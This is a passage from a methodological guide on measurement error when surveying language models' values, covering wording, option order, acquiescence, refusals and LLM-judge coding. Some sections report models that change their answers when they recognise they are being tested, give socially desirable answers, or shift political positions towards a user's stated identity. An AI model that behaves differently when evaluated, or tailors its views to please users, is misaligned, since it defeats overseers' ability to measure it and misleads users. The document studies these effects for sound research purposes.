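| Layout, such as spacing and capital letters | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels, such as numbers for letters | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

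Answers to value questions were less stable under every kind of change. Meaningless changes to spacing and capitalization mattered more than paraphrasing. However, Kamal and colleagues paraphrased the instruction, not the survey question, which may be why paraphrasing seems to matter less here than in the World Values Survey experiment.

To test for wording effects, a researcher writes several variants of the prompt before seeing any scores and runs every item in each variant. Averaging the scores across variants also reduces the error. If scores from different wordings have a standard deviation of 8 points, a score from one randomly chosen wording is typically 8 points from the average over all such wordings, an average of five wordings is 3.6 points away, and an average of ten is 2.5 points away. The researcher should also report the range of scores across wordings. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports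 that models' answers to a questionnaire about their own welfare also change when the questions are reworded without changing their meaning, so wording effects are not limited to political questions.

### Option order and labels

A model that always picks the first of four options will score 0.25 on Kamal and colleagues' measure if the options are rotated through all four positions. They report 0.328 for value questions, which is not far above that. Their figure for questions with correct answers, 0.485, is also surprisingly low, and they identify the models only by family, so the results may exaggerate the problem for the strongest current models. Qwen was steadier than the others but was still least steady when the order changed.

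Moving an answer from first to second place usually changes its letter from A to B as well, which mixes two effects. A researcher can separate them by varying position and letter independently. Recall the model that chose trust 80% of the time when that answer came first and 54% when it came second. Suppose the researcher adds two prompts in which the first answer carries the letter B:

| | Trust labelled A | Trust labelled B | Average |
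|---|---|---|---|
| Trust listed first | 80% | 66% | 73% |
| Trust listed second | 68% | 54% | 61% |
| Average | 74% | 60% | 67% |

Listing an answer first adds 12 points and labeling it A adds 14, which together account for the 26-point difference. A researcher who shuffled the order of the answers but always labeled the trust answer A would remove only the position effect.

Early work found that option labels strongly affect models' answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. Every model markedly favoured or avoided A, and a preference for A persisted when the option labelled A appeared in random positions. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which removing the letters reduced a measure of uneven selection in GPT-3.5 from 5.5 to 1.0, while moving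 the letters around changed little. The preferred letter depends on the model. In a balanced set of 1,000 questions, GPT-3.5 chose C most often (32%), and LLaMA-30B chose A most often (35%).

The position of an answer can also have a large effect. In Rupprecht and colleagues' experiment, moving an answer from first to last place made Llama 3.1 8B more than 20 times as likely to choose it. An increase that large is possible only if the model rarely chose the answer when it came first, as in a rise from 2% to 40%. The direction of these effects varies from model to model, so researchers cannot apply the same correction to all of them.

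The remedy is to counterbalance the answers by presenting each one equally often in each position and with each label. Rotating four options takes four prompts per item, whereas using every order takes 24. Rotating a rating scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would make it confusing, so researchers usually present it forwards and backwards. The middle answer stays in the middle, so any preference for that position remains. In the studies that Didenko and colleagues review, neither telling the model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason step by step removes the bias.

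Counterbalancing also makes better use of a fixed budget than repetition does. In one cited comparison, GPT-4 judged other models' replies using either six repeated judgements or, at the same cost, three repeats in counterbalanced positions. Its agreement with human judges was slightly higher with counterbalancing (62.5%) than with repetition (60.9%).

Counterbalancing the order of the answers cannot reveal an opinion if the model's answers don't reflect one. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the possible orders, the models without instruction tuning gave each answer almost equally often, whatever the question. Such a model can seem to represent a group only because that group is evenly split. If it chooses trust 50% of the time, it is 2 points from a group in which 52% trust others and 16 points from one in which 34% do. The questions in this experiment were about facts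 such as sex and health insurance, for which a model has no true answer, so near-random replies are less surprising than they would be for values. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same link between even splits and apparent representation in opinion surveys.

A score of 50% is therefore ambiguous. One model may choose equality in both orders for half of the items and reject it in both orders for the other half, while another may always choose the first option. Both score 50%, but only the first model's answers depend on the content. Reporting the share of items with the same substantive answer in both orders distinguishes the two models.

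### Response format

The number of answer options affects how consistently a model answers. In Rupprecht and colleagues' tests, models reproduced their original answers less often on 10-point scales than on 4-point scales. Given 11 options, every model except the smallest chose the middle one significantly more often than any other. Adding a middle category to a shorter scale also moved the larger models' average answers towards the centre. A moderate score could therefore reflect moderate answers or a tendency to pick the middle option. Running the same items with and without a middle option shows how much the score depends on that option.

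Closed answers also differ from what a model writes freely. Röttger and colleagues found that ten of the twelve earlier studies using the Political Compass forced models to choose one of the four answers, because models otherwise often chose none. To compare forced choices with written opinions, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write texts, such as a blog post, that clearly agreed or disagreed with each proposition. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in writing. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

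This one-way movement suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement, though the writing tasks may instead have encouraged disagreement. Either way, most of the changes that affected the economic axis moved the models to the right, about two-thirds of them for GPT-3.5 and 70% for Mistral. Written answers also changed with the wording of the task. Across the ten writing prompts, GPT-3.5 switched sides on 13 propositions, compared with 23 in the multiple-choice format.

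Newer research has examined a compromise that lets the model decline to take a side. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare pairs of values, drawn from a set of 16 that included truthfulness and privacy, and choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They ranked each model's values separately for the two tasks and correlated the rankings. When Llama 3.1 405B had to take a side in both tasks, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, because the ranking then used only comparisons with a definite answer. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below.

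A researcher could use these results to argue that stated values predict choices or that they do not, depending on the format. The high correlation also covers less than it seems to, because between 48% and 100% of the answers to the abstract comparisons were neutral. For some models, the ranking is therefore based on a minority of the pairs. Researchers should report the share of neutral answers next to the correlation.

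The question format should match the estimand. When researchers have to use a closed test as a proxy for written advice, they can run a subsample of items in both formats and report how often the answer changes.

### Agreeing with everything

Some people tend to agree with statements whatever they say, a response bias called acquiescence. A test in which agreement always indicates the value cannot tell this habit from the value itself. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each answer with the equation

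*x* = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + ε

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's position on the construct, *b* is the response bias and ε is random error. The key *k* is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-worded item, one with which a high scorer should disagree.

Suppose four models rate two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with no random error. In the first test, both statements favour equality: "Everyone should have the same opportunities" and "The law should treat everybody alike". The second test replaces the statement about the law with "Some people should have more rights than others" and scores this new statement in reverse, as 6 minus the answer.

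| Model | True position (θ) | Response bias (*b*) | Answers, both items in favour | Score | Answers, one item reversed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2, 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | +2 | 5, 5 | 5 | 5, 5 | 3 |
| D | 4 | +1 | 5, 5 | 5 | 5, 3 | 4 |

The answers in the first test correlate perfectly across the four models, so Cronbach's alpha is 1. A researcher would normally conclude that the items measure one thing very reliably, and they do, but it is mostly the tendency to agree with statements. Model C agrees strongly with everything and gets the highest possible score for equality, although its true position is neutral. In the second test, it agrees both that everyone should have the same opportunities and that some people should have more rights, and its score falls to 3. The correlation between the two scored items drops from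 1 to −0.75, which reveals the influence of this tendency on the answers.

Averaging the ordinary items (*F*) and the unscored answers to the reversed items (*R*) separates position from bias:

θ = *m* + ½(*F* − *R*)

*b* = ½(*F* + *R*) − *m*

For model D, the position is 3 + ½(5 − 3) = 4 and the bias is ½(5 + 3) − 3 = 1. Across many respondents, the correlation ρ between *F* and *R* shows which of the two explains more of the differences. A real difference in position moves the averages in opposite directions, and a response bias moves them in the same direction. If position and bias are independent and random error is negligible, then

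ρ = (variance of *b* − variance of θ) / (variance of *b* + variance of θ)

and the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2. In the example ρ is +0.75, and the formula attributes about 88% of the differences to bias.

Meyer and colleagues applied this test to 56 models, using a 300-item questionnaire on five personality traits that 20,993 people had also completed. The correlations between ordinary and reversed items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Response bias therefore accounted for 81–90% of the variance between models and 9–16% of the variance between people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations still ranged from +0.55 to +0.74 without them.

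These percentages describe differences between respondents. If all 56 models had similar personalities, even a moderate response bias would account for most of the remaining differences. The result is therefore strong evidence against ranking models by such questionnaires, but weaker evidence about how far any one model's score is from its true position, which also depends on the size of the bias. On a broader set of instruments, the absolute bias averaged 0.48 scale units in the open-weight models, 0.23 in ten proprietary ones, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 0.09 for the average person. Among the open-weight models, bias decreased only weakly with model size, and the decrease was not statistically significant.

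Meyer and colleagues examined 29 psychometric instruments, including the five personality scales and questionnaires and tasks about risk. The higher the proportion of reversed items in an instrument, the less consistent the models' answers were (*r* = −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with almost no reversed items, while the average correlation between items was close to zero on balanced ones. The pattern held across ten ways of presenting the questions, including one that reversed the answer scale throughout. None of the instruments measured values, so the exact figures may not apply to a test of equality, but many value questionnaires also consist mainly of statements that a high scorer would endorse.

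The result casts some doubt on the high alphas in Contreras's questionnaire written for language models. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree with items may have inflated them, particularly for boldness and verbosity, which kept few reversed items.

If a test has equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items (balanced keys), a uniform tendency to agree or disagree does not change the average score. Choices between actions need the same balance, so in a set of dilemmas the egalitarian action should be option A in half and option B in the other half. Keeping the statements and reversing the answer scale for half of them takes less work than writing reversed items. The textbook chapter *Acquiescence Bias* cites a study in which this improved accuracy in people, but Meyer and colleagues say it is untested in models.

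Some models were biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Training that rewards agreeing with users should push most models towards agreement, so it does not readily explain this pattern. Meyer and colleagues do not reach a conclusion about the cause.

### Socially desirable answers

People also tend to give answers that make them look good. A respondent who does this agrees with "I treat everyone fairly" and disagrees with "I look down on some people", as a fair person would. Balanced keys therefore do not correct for social desirability bias, and in Meyer and colleagues' equation this bias is part of θ.

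Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found this tendency when they gave 100 personality items, in batches of different sizes, to models including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. As the batch grew from one item to 20, GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable end of all five traits, by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. When shown five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell that they came from a personality questionnaire more than 90% of the time.

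A longer batch changes other things too, such as how many of its own answers the model can try to match. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test, even when it saw only one item, had about the same effect as showing it five. This supports the explanation that recognising the test changed its answers. Wording every item in reverse roughly halved the shift, so a tendency to agree may explain part of it but not all of it.

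In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with specified personalities, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, the second instruction moved all five traits in the desirable direction in every model, and all 45 shifts were significant.

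They then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair measured different traits but were almost equally desirable, and the model had to choose which described the person better. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired format recovered the specified personalities somewhat less accurately than ratings did, perhaps partly because it collected half as many answers. The experiment shows that models can adjust ratings to look good when told to and that matched pairs make this harder, but not how much models do this without being told.

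To match statements in a test of equality, the researcher pairs a statement about equal treatment with one about something equally admired, such as keeping promises. This requires ratings of how desirable each statement is, and those ratings may differ between cultures. The researcher can also ask the same items once with a promise of anonymity and once with a warning that the answers will be public, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) does. If only the public answers are virtuous, the score depends on who the model is told will see its answers.

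### When a model recognises a test

Current models sometimes remark that someone is testing them. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI characters answered a series of ethical questions in one conversation, and a character designed to be wary of exploitation commented on the "lightning round" of scenarios. Such comments became more frequent as the conversation went on. Each character answered each question only once, so these are illustrations rather than estimates, but they suggest that how often a test is recognized may depend on the persona as well as the model.

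A model's recognition that it is being tested biases its score only if it changes the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that a model may internally distinguish a test from ordinary use yet behave the same in both. It measures the effect by presenting matched requests in a test-like and a natural form and taking the absolute difference between the results. Harmless requests serve as a control because the difference between the two forms should be close to zero for them. Value evaluations should also keep the sign of the difference, which shows whether the test makes the model look better or worse.

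The clearest sign that recognizing a test can change a model's answers comes from a task that was not a questionnaire. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. When the researchers began each prompt by saying it was part of an evaluation, the bias fell in almost all the models they tested. Without that sentence, most models gave little or no sign of suspecting a test. If survey items have a similar effect, a value questionnaire could understate how much a model's values influence its everyday answers.

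The simplest precautions against a model recognising a test are to put one item in each session and to phrase it as a user might. A researcher can then state explicitly in half of the runs that the prompt is a test. If the scores barely differ, recognition is probably a minor source of error for that test, although a model that had already recognised the test without being told would show no difference either.

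### Comparing versions on the same items

Survey methodologists measure wording effects with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of the sample get different versions of a question. They need two groups because a person who has answered one version will remember it when answering the other. A researcher testing a model can run both versions of every item in separate sessions, which measures the wording effect much more precisely.

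Suppose a researcher asks 40 items in both an old and a new wording, and the new wording raises the share of egalitarian answers by an average of 6 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points in the change across items. The standard error is 20/√40, or 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from just below 0 to about 12. If the researcher had instead used each wording on a different set of 20 items, with a standard deviation of 30 points between items, the standard error would have been 9.5 points. Even the paired design leaves it uncertain whether the new wording has any effect, so failing to find a difference with 40 items does not prove that a test is robust.

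Effects can also combine. In Rupprecht and colleagues' data, a paraphrase with reversed answers was usually worse than either change alone, so testing one change at a time can miss the largest shifts. But testing every combination can take many prompts, such as 960 for a single run of a test with 48 items, five wordings, two option orders and two contexts (with and without a statement that it is a test). A smaller design uses both orders for every item and assigns wordings and contexts at random.

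### When a new wording changes the question

A model's answers can differ between two wordings because the wordings differ in meaning, and such a difference is not an error. If a model gave identical answers to Pew's two versions of the trust question, its answers would be consistent but would not reflect a difference in meaning that people notice. Averaging the answers to the two versions would not give a valid result for either question.

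Reverse-worded items raise the same difficulty. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* argues that answers can be inconsistent in a statistical model without being logically inconsistent. For example, a respondent may reject both "The state should reduce income differences" and "The state should protect income differences" because they want the state to leave incomes alone. The formula for *b* would count this as a tendency to disagree. With personality items, a model could also reasonably reject both "I like to go to parties" and a statement about preferring to stay at home, because neither applies to it.

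This objection probably does not explain most of Meyer and colleagues' result. The same items produced strongly negative correlations in people, and leaving out reversed items that contained a negation hardly changed the models' correlations. Many models also tended to agree with statements, which is harder to justify when two statements conflict. *The Ephemeral Nature of Wording Effects* found that only a small proportion of human respondents answered ordinary and reversed items differently over three waves of a survey, and it recommends keeping reversed items.

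Researchers can often tell whether a new version changes the question before running a model. Changing the letters or the order of two answers does not, so averaging over these versions is safe. Paraphrases should be checked by people who do not know the results, especially when a language model wrote them. Rupprecht and colleagues checked theirs by hand and still warned that meanings might have changed. If the checkers disagree, a split-ballot experiment with human respondents can help. A wording that substantially shifts people's answers has probably changed the question, and researchers should report its score separately.

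## Recording, coding and scoring the answers: nonresponse and processing error

Suppose one item in a test of how much a model values equality describes a manager who can split a bonus equally (option A) or give it all to the best performer (option B). The model replies: "A fair manager could do either. Sharing the bonus protects morale, but results matter too. If the team depends on cooperation, I would lean towards sharing it." The researcher has to record, code and score this reply to turn it into a number, and each step can add error.

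If a length limit cuts the reply off after two sentences, the researcher never sees the lean towards sharing. A program that looks for the first standalone capital A will find the article in "A fair manager" and record option A, which is right only by accident. A coder who reads the whole reply may record A, or may record "it depends" because of the condition about cooperation. The scoring rule must then give a conditional answer a full point, half a point or nothing. When the researcher averages the items, this one may count for more or less than the others, depending on how many usable replies the model gave to each.

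### When there is no usable answer

Some missing answers reflect the researcher's settings more than the model's values. *ATLAS* (2025), a test of scientific reasoning, reports that length limits cut off more than 8% of one model's answers and more than 10% of another's. Malformed output can be far more common in small models. On one multiple-choice test in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching program failed to find an answer in 47.4% of replies from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 1.3% for a Gemma model nine times its size. Researchers can reduce these losses by raising the length limit and reading a sample of the failures.

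Refusals and non-committal replies are different because they are part of the model's behaviour. Timoneda (2026) reported them as a result in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. Scripted users revealed a political identity over several messages to one of six AI systems, asked whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 7% of its answers, Gemma 4 in 100%, and the other four systems in 76% to 92%.

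These rates depend on what counts as a refusal. Timoneda counts an answer as a position if the system presents a view as its own. "I think both sides have real merit" is therefore a position in the middle, but if the system says it has no opinions and lists each side's arguments, that is a refusal. Studies that record only explicit refusals find far fewer refusals.

How a researcher treats missing answers can change a score by more than 20 points and reverse a ranking. Suppose two models answer 100 dilemmas. Model A chooses equality in 48, the other option in 12 and neither in 40. Model B chooses equality in 70, the other option in 25 and neither in 5. When the researcher repeats the unanswered dilemmas and insists on a choice, A chooses equality in 10 of its 40 and B in 3 of its 5.

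| Treatment of missing answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 48/60 = 80% | 70/95 = 74% |
| Count each as half | 68/100 = 68% | 72.5/100 = 72.5% |
| Force a choice | 58/100 = 58% | 73/100 = 73% |
| Lowest and highest possible score | 48–88% | 70–75% |

Model A appears more egalitarian only if the researcher drops the missing answers. Survey statisticians have a formula for the difference this makes:

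nonresponse bias = share missing × (average of the answers given − average of the answers missing)

For model A this is 0.40 × (80 − 25) = 22 points, the difference between 80% and 58%. The formula needs a figure for the missing answers. Answers obtained by forcing a model to choose are an imperfect substitute, because the demand can change the answer. Without such a figure, a researcher can still report the range in the last row, which requires no assumptions about the missing answers and is narrow enough to be useful for model B.

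Dropping the missing answers estimates how often a model favours equality when it takes a side, and forcing a choice estimates what it picks when it cannot decline. Both are reasonable estimands. Counting a refusal as half is harder to defend, because it makes a model that never answers look like one that takes a moderate position. In Timoneda's data, when DeepSeek answered, its average position on a scale from 0 (abortion always illegal) to 10 (always legal) ranged from 0.1 for strongly conservative users to 8.2. But it refused 76% of the time, so scoring each refusal as 5 made it look moderate with all users.

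Timoneda also calculated worst-case bounds. GPT-5.5's position moved towards the user's by 0.79 points for each step on a five-step scale of political identity, and the bounds ran from 0.32 to 1.08, so the direction of the effect does not depend on the refusals. DeepSeek's estimate was larger, at 1.53 points, but it rests on the minority of answers in which the model took a position, and its bounds ran from −2.04 to 2.76.

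Researchers handle missing answers in many ways. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) excludes invalid outputs. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 72 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and left out six that failed his criteria for refusals and completeness. He replaced unreadable answers from the rest with the neutral midpoint. For GYROval, Didenko and colleagues excluded refusals, then checked the results by replacing each refusal with the most common answer to that item. This replacement is cautious when answers are missing at random, but it assumes that the model would have answered the same way when it refused as when it didn't.

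Dropping a question for every model if any model refuses it keeps the comparison fair but changes what the test covers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used this rule with the European Social Survey. The questions it removed included the two that people most often declined to answer, which asked about their left–right position (14.9% missing) and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). The remaining questions are therefore on less sensitive topics, and a researcher studying how models handle controversial subjects loses some of the best items.

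Missing answers do the most harm when they are more common in one of the conditions a study compares. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models abstained at different rates depending on the information in the prompt. Abstention rates can also vary with the language of the prompt. Timoneda cites a test in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. Comparing only the answers it gave would mean comparing answers to about four-fifths of the English questions with answers to a tenth of the Russian ones. The simplest safeguard is to report the refusal rate for each model, language and topic beside the score.

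Human reference data have gaps too. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), 83.8% of respondents to an American election survey answered all ten items. The other 16.2% may differ from the rest, so the researchers kept the answers these respondents did give instead of excluding them. They then repeated the comparison with "no answer" as an extra category and reached the same conclusions.

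### Four ways to get a closed answer

A researcher who needs one of a fixed set of answers can read the probability of the first token, calculate the probability of each complete answer, restrict the output to valid answers, or let the model write freely and code the text afterwards.

In the earlier example of the trust question, the model's first-token probabilities of 60% for "A" (trust) and 30% for "B" became 67% for trust after rescaling. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, also tested a method based on whole answers, such as "A. Strongly agree". It uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, which equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The score for answer *i* is

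*p*(i) = (1/perplexity of *i*) / (sum of 1/perplexity over all answers)

Suppose each answer is eight tokens long and the model, once it has written the letter, copies the rest with near certainty. The geometric mean is 0.6^(1/8) = 0.938 for A and 0.3^(1/8) = 0.860 for B, so the score for trust is 0.938/1.798, or 52%. Averaging over seven near-certain tokens has removed most of the preference from the score, although the model's probabilities have not changed.

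Shen and colleagues put 206 World Values Survey questions to models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using three prompt styles and varying the order and labels of the answers. The whole-answer method gave the most stable distributions. The arithmetic above may explain part of that stability, because scores that are always close to even cannot change much. Shen and colleagues note that a method that always assigned equal probabilities would be perfectly stable but meaningless. In some models, the top answer also changed less often with the whole-answer method, which the narrower scores do not explain.

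None of the methods was stable enough to use with a single prompt, although larger models were more stable. First-token results also depended on which token was read, because many models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens. Reading the wrong one could change the top answer to more than half of the questions, so researchers should add up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same answer.

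In the free-text method, Shen and colleagues sampled ten replies to each prompt and counted the choices. With only ten replies, an answer with a 10% probability will be missing from about a third of samples. They divided each reply with no valid choice equally among the answers. If there are four possible answers and a model picks A in eight replies and refuses in two, A gets 85% and the others get 5% each. A model that refused every time would appear evenly divided among the answers.

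*Survey Response Generation*, by Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, compares more methods on a larger scale. It used ten open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to produce 32 million simulated answers to American and German surveys. Each question appeared with full-text or lettered options, in the original or reversed order. The table shows how well the answers agreed across these versions in models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. The measure, kappa (κ), is

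κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

| Method | What the researcher records | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Probabilities of the first token | 0.27 |
| First token, restricted | The same, with only valid answers allowed | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Probabilities after a fixed opening such as "My answer is" | 0.32 |
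| Restricted choice | One valid answer in a fixed format | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | Written reasoning, then one valid answer | 0.69 |
| Stated distribution | A percentage that the model writes for each answer | 0.60 |
| Free text, then choice | An unrestricted reply that the same model then classifies | 0.76 |
| Free text, then distribution | An unrestricted reply that the same model converts to percentages | 0.69 |

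The restricted choice also predicted individual people's answers better than first-token probabilities on the three election surveys, raising F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, by 0.15 to 0.24. On a fourth survey, about social and cultural change, it made no significant difference. Asking the model to state percentages worked best for matching the distribution of answers within social groups. Written reasoning did not consistently help. Ahnert and colleagues advise against the methods based on token probabilities and suggest trying restricted output first, because it takes much less computation than free text.

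That advice is for simulating people. The prompt told the model to act as a political scientist predicting a respondent's answers, and Ahnert and colleagues say that evaluating the model itself is a different goal. The method that best predicts German votes may not be the best way to record what a chatbot tells its users. The agreement figures apply better to evaluating the model, since a value score should not depend on whether the options have letters.

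Restricted output also hides nonresponse, because a model that can produce only "A" or "B" has a refusal rate of zero even if it would otherwise have refused. Researchers using this method can include "no answer" among the valid outputs or run some of the items without restrictions to estimate how many refusals the format suppresses.

A better extraction method doesn't make the recorded values more useful for predicting choices. For each survey question, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write everyday scenarios with two opposing actions. In one, a spouse suggests moving elderly parents into the home, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes assisted living. The models being tested rated each action separately, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the probability of the matching survey answer, such as "family is very important". The correlation was mostly between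 0.1 and 0.3 with every extraction method. It reached about 0.4 for free text in two Qwen models and was absent or negative in some weaker models.

Noise in both measures lowers these figures, though averaging over prompts and option orders should have removed some of it from the survey answers. The scenarios also add other considerations, so someone who values family highly could reasonably choose assisted living because the parents need medical care. The result is therefore good evidence against using the survey answers to predict specific decisions, but weak evidence that the answers are meaningless.

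### Reading free text with a program

The easiest way to code free text is to search it for a pattern, such as a letter after the word "answer". Models format their replies differently, so this can favour one model over another. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that a Gemma model appeared to beat a Qwen model on a knowledge test when a program extracted the answers, but did worse according to both human readers and an LLM judge. The program had missed answers in bold, italics or boxes.

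Extraction rules can also fail in particular languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available program for scoring mathematics answers that treats a full stop as the decimal point, which is wrong in French and German. In a value evaluation, a rule that recognises only the English words "agree" and "disagree" could make a model seem to hold fewer opinions in Hindi. Reading 50 replies per language by hand would reveal most such mistakes before they affect the scores.

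### LLM judges as coders

Survey organisations have long employed people to code open-ended answers. The coders follow a codebook that defines each category and gives examples, and two of them code some of the same answers so that the researcher can measure agreement. An LLM judge does the same job when it assigns a reply to "favours equality", "favours the other goal" or "takes no side", and researchers can check it in the same way.

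*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the instructions can change a language model's judgments. The study repeatedly gave models the same two business plans and changed only the prompt. Asking which plan was better written, instead of which was more likely to succeed, moved the result by 12 to 13 percentage points. Telling the model to judge as an environmental activist moved it by 69 points compared with an investor and 85 compared with a founder. Naming Elon Musk or Peter Thiel as a plan's backer, instead of someone unknown, moved it by about 13 points.

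The largest of these effects are the least surprising, because an activist and a founder have different reasons to like a business plan. The prompts arguably called for different opinions, and a judge that ignored its role would not have followed the instruction. The effect of the famous names is more worrying because a backer's fame should not matter to someone assessing the plan itself. In a value evaluation, a judge could similarly treat a reply differently when it can see which company's model wrote it, so researchers should remove names before coding.

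Camuffo and colleagues also report that six models agreed barely more than they would by chance, with an average κ of 0.026. That figure is hard to interpret, as they acknowledge in a note, because κ is meant for coders who classify many different texts. If two coders judge one pair of plans many times, and each independently chooses plan A 85% of the time, κ is about 0 even though both clearly prefer A. The raw choices are better evidence of disagreement. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose plan A every time, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose plan B 85% of the time. Single-model judgements also varied. GPT-4o's probability of choosing A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 across 100 identical requests, and the range persisted at temperature zero.

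Value coding with a detailed codebook can be much more consistent. Timoneda used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to code 27,828 answers as taking a position, refusing, or stating one side as plain fact. The two models assigned the same label to 93.9% of the answers (κ = 0.885). On the question of whether Nazism was evil, they agreed on 98.0% of the labels, but κ was only 0.249 because almost every answer took a position, so chance would have produced about 97% agreement. Researchers should therefore report both percent agreement and κ.

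One serious error occurred despite careful instructions. The judges saw each answer without the question or the earlier conversation. After the user demanded a straight answer about Nazism, 85% of the replies had five words or fewer, and most were just "Yes". Often one judge scored such a reply 5 and the other 0, on a scale where 10 is the strongest condemnation. The average of 2.5 suggested that Gemma and Grok had softened under pressure, although "Yes" meant that Nazism was evil. Timoneda corrected the scores with a rule for short answers, and the apparent softening disappeared. Giving the judges the question as well would probably have prevented the error.

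### When coders agree and are wrong

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) argues that agreement with human coders makes a judge reliable but does not show that it measures the intended construct. A judge could code a reply as caring because it contains words such as "suffering", even if the reply only reports an injury. Human coders who skim the text might make the same mistake, and the judge's agreement with them would then look like evidence of accuracy.

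Pita reviews several studies in which agreement between a model and human raters was misleading, or changing the prompt reversed the model's error. In one, ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other but only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. In two others, GPT-4 coded comments for moral foundations. When the researchers asked about each foundation separately, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had coded as respect for authority. When they asked about all the foundations at once, it overused the authority code, and at most 19% of those codes were correct. The results for care were stable, so a judge that passes a check on one value may still fail on another.

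Errors that depend on who or what produced the text can create false findings. Pita describes a study of 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 codes, language models made coding errors that were related to interviewees' characteristics. A program trained on codes assigned by humans made such errors for only one code.

The following example shows how the same thing could happen in a value evaluation. Suppose half of a model's replies favour equality in both English and Hindi. The judge recognises 95% of the egalitarian replies in English and 80% in Hindi, and in both languages it wrongly codes 10% of the other replies as egalitarian. The observed shares are

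English: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 52.5%

Hindi: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 45%

The judge is right almost 89% of the time overall, but it produced a 7.5-point difference that does not exist in the replies.

### Remedies for coding error

The codebook should define each code and explain how to treat borderline cases, such as a reply that leans one way if some condition holds. Pita recommends breaking a construct into yes-or-no questions, requiring a quotation from the text to support each answer, and combining the answers by a stated rule. For equality, the questions might be whether the reply compares how people are treated, whether it recommends equal treatment, and whether it gives fairness as a reason. For a reply that recommends equal pay only to avoid a lawsuit, the first two answers would be yes and the third no. The method can reasonably be expected to improve on an ordinary codebook,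 but Pita only outlines it and leaves a full demonstration to later work.

A human-coded subsample shows how often the judge is wrong and allows a correction. If people find that the judge recognises 80% of egalitarian replies in Hindi and wrongly codes 10% of the others, the corrected share is

(observed share − false positive rate) / (recognition rate − false positive rate) = (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 50%

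The subsample has to cover every language and model in the comparison, because the error rates may differ among them. It also has to be large enough to estimate each rate precisely. With 100 egalitarian replies in Hindi, the recognition rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 points.

Timoneda checked the judges against 700 answers about abortion that he had scored by hand. The judges excluded 555 of them as refusals or disputed cases, but he had placed 208 of those slightly on the permissive side of the midpoint. The judges' ratings of the other 145 answers correlated with his at 0.74 and were 0.54 points lower on average. All 700 answers came from one earlier GPT model that never argued for restricting abortion, so the check cannot show how well the judges score restrictive answers.

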